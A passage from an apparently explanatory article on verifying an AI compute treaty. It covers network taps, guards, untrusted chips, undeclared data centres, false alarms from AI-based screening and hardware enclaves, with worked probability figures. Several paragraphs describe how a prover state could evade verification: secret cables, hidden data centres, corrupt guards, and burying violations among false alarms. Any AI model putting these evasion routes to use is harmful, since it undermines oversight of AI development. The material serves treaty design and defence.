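| The prover has declared all its data centres | Irrelevant to a cloud customer | Needed |

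The guards are probably the most demanding requirement, since a single secret cable could bypass every tap. Cankaya wants constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cables and everyone who enters, with sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts. Nobody has yet decided how to install the equipment securely or supply it with power.

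Cankaya treats every chip as untrusted unless the side that relies on it manufactured it domestically. The United States and China might be able to make their own small controllers and taps, but many other countries could not and would have to decide whose chips to trust.

### Undeclared data centres and false alarms

Taps work only in data centres that the verifier knows about. One reader of the draft objected that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, because a government and its companies could otherwise build a secret data centre together. Cankaya agreed that this was very important, but treated it as outside the draft's scope and expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

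It is reasonable to solve the two problems separately, but a treaty would need both solutions. At the chip speed and 40% use assumed earlier, a secret data centre with 10,000 AI chips could reach MIRI's strict threshold in about three days, and even perfect taps at other sites would not reveal it. Tracking of chips would probably have to start at the factories that make them, and some of those could be in the prover's own country.

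Other readers doubted that random checks would deter cheating if the checks often raised false alarms. Recomputation can show fairly clearly which model ran, but another AI system would have to judge whether somebody had used it for a forbidden purpose. Suppose this system screens 10,000 records a day, of which 10 are violations. If it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 110 alarms a day, and only one in 11 is genuine. A prover might be able to hide its violations among the false alarms, especially if inspectors got used to dismissing them.

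### Enclaves as an extra layer

Cankaya accepts hardware keys and seals as extra protection as long as the system does not depend on them alone, so the prover's servers could keep using commercial enclaves. Combined with jointly chosen host software, the enclaves would help against secret work that sends out only short messages, which the taps are bad at detecting. The taps and recomputation would help against forged attestations.

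Suppose the taps miss a certain violation 10% of the time and the enclaves miss it 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, both miss it with probability

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

Adding even these unreliable enclaves would halve the prover's chance of escaping detection, from 10% to 5%. But a corrupt guard could let a technician lay a secret cable and attach an interposer on the same visit. If the taps failed only in this way, the enclaves would always fail with them, and the chance would stay at 10%. The two governments could reduce this risk by having separate teams guard the servers and the cables.
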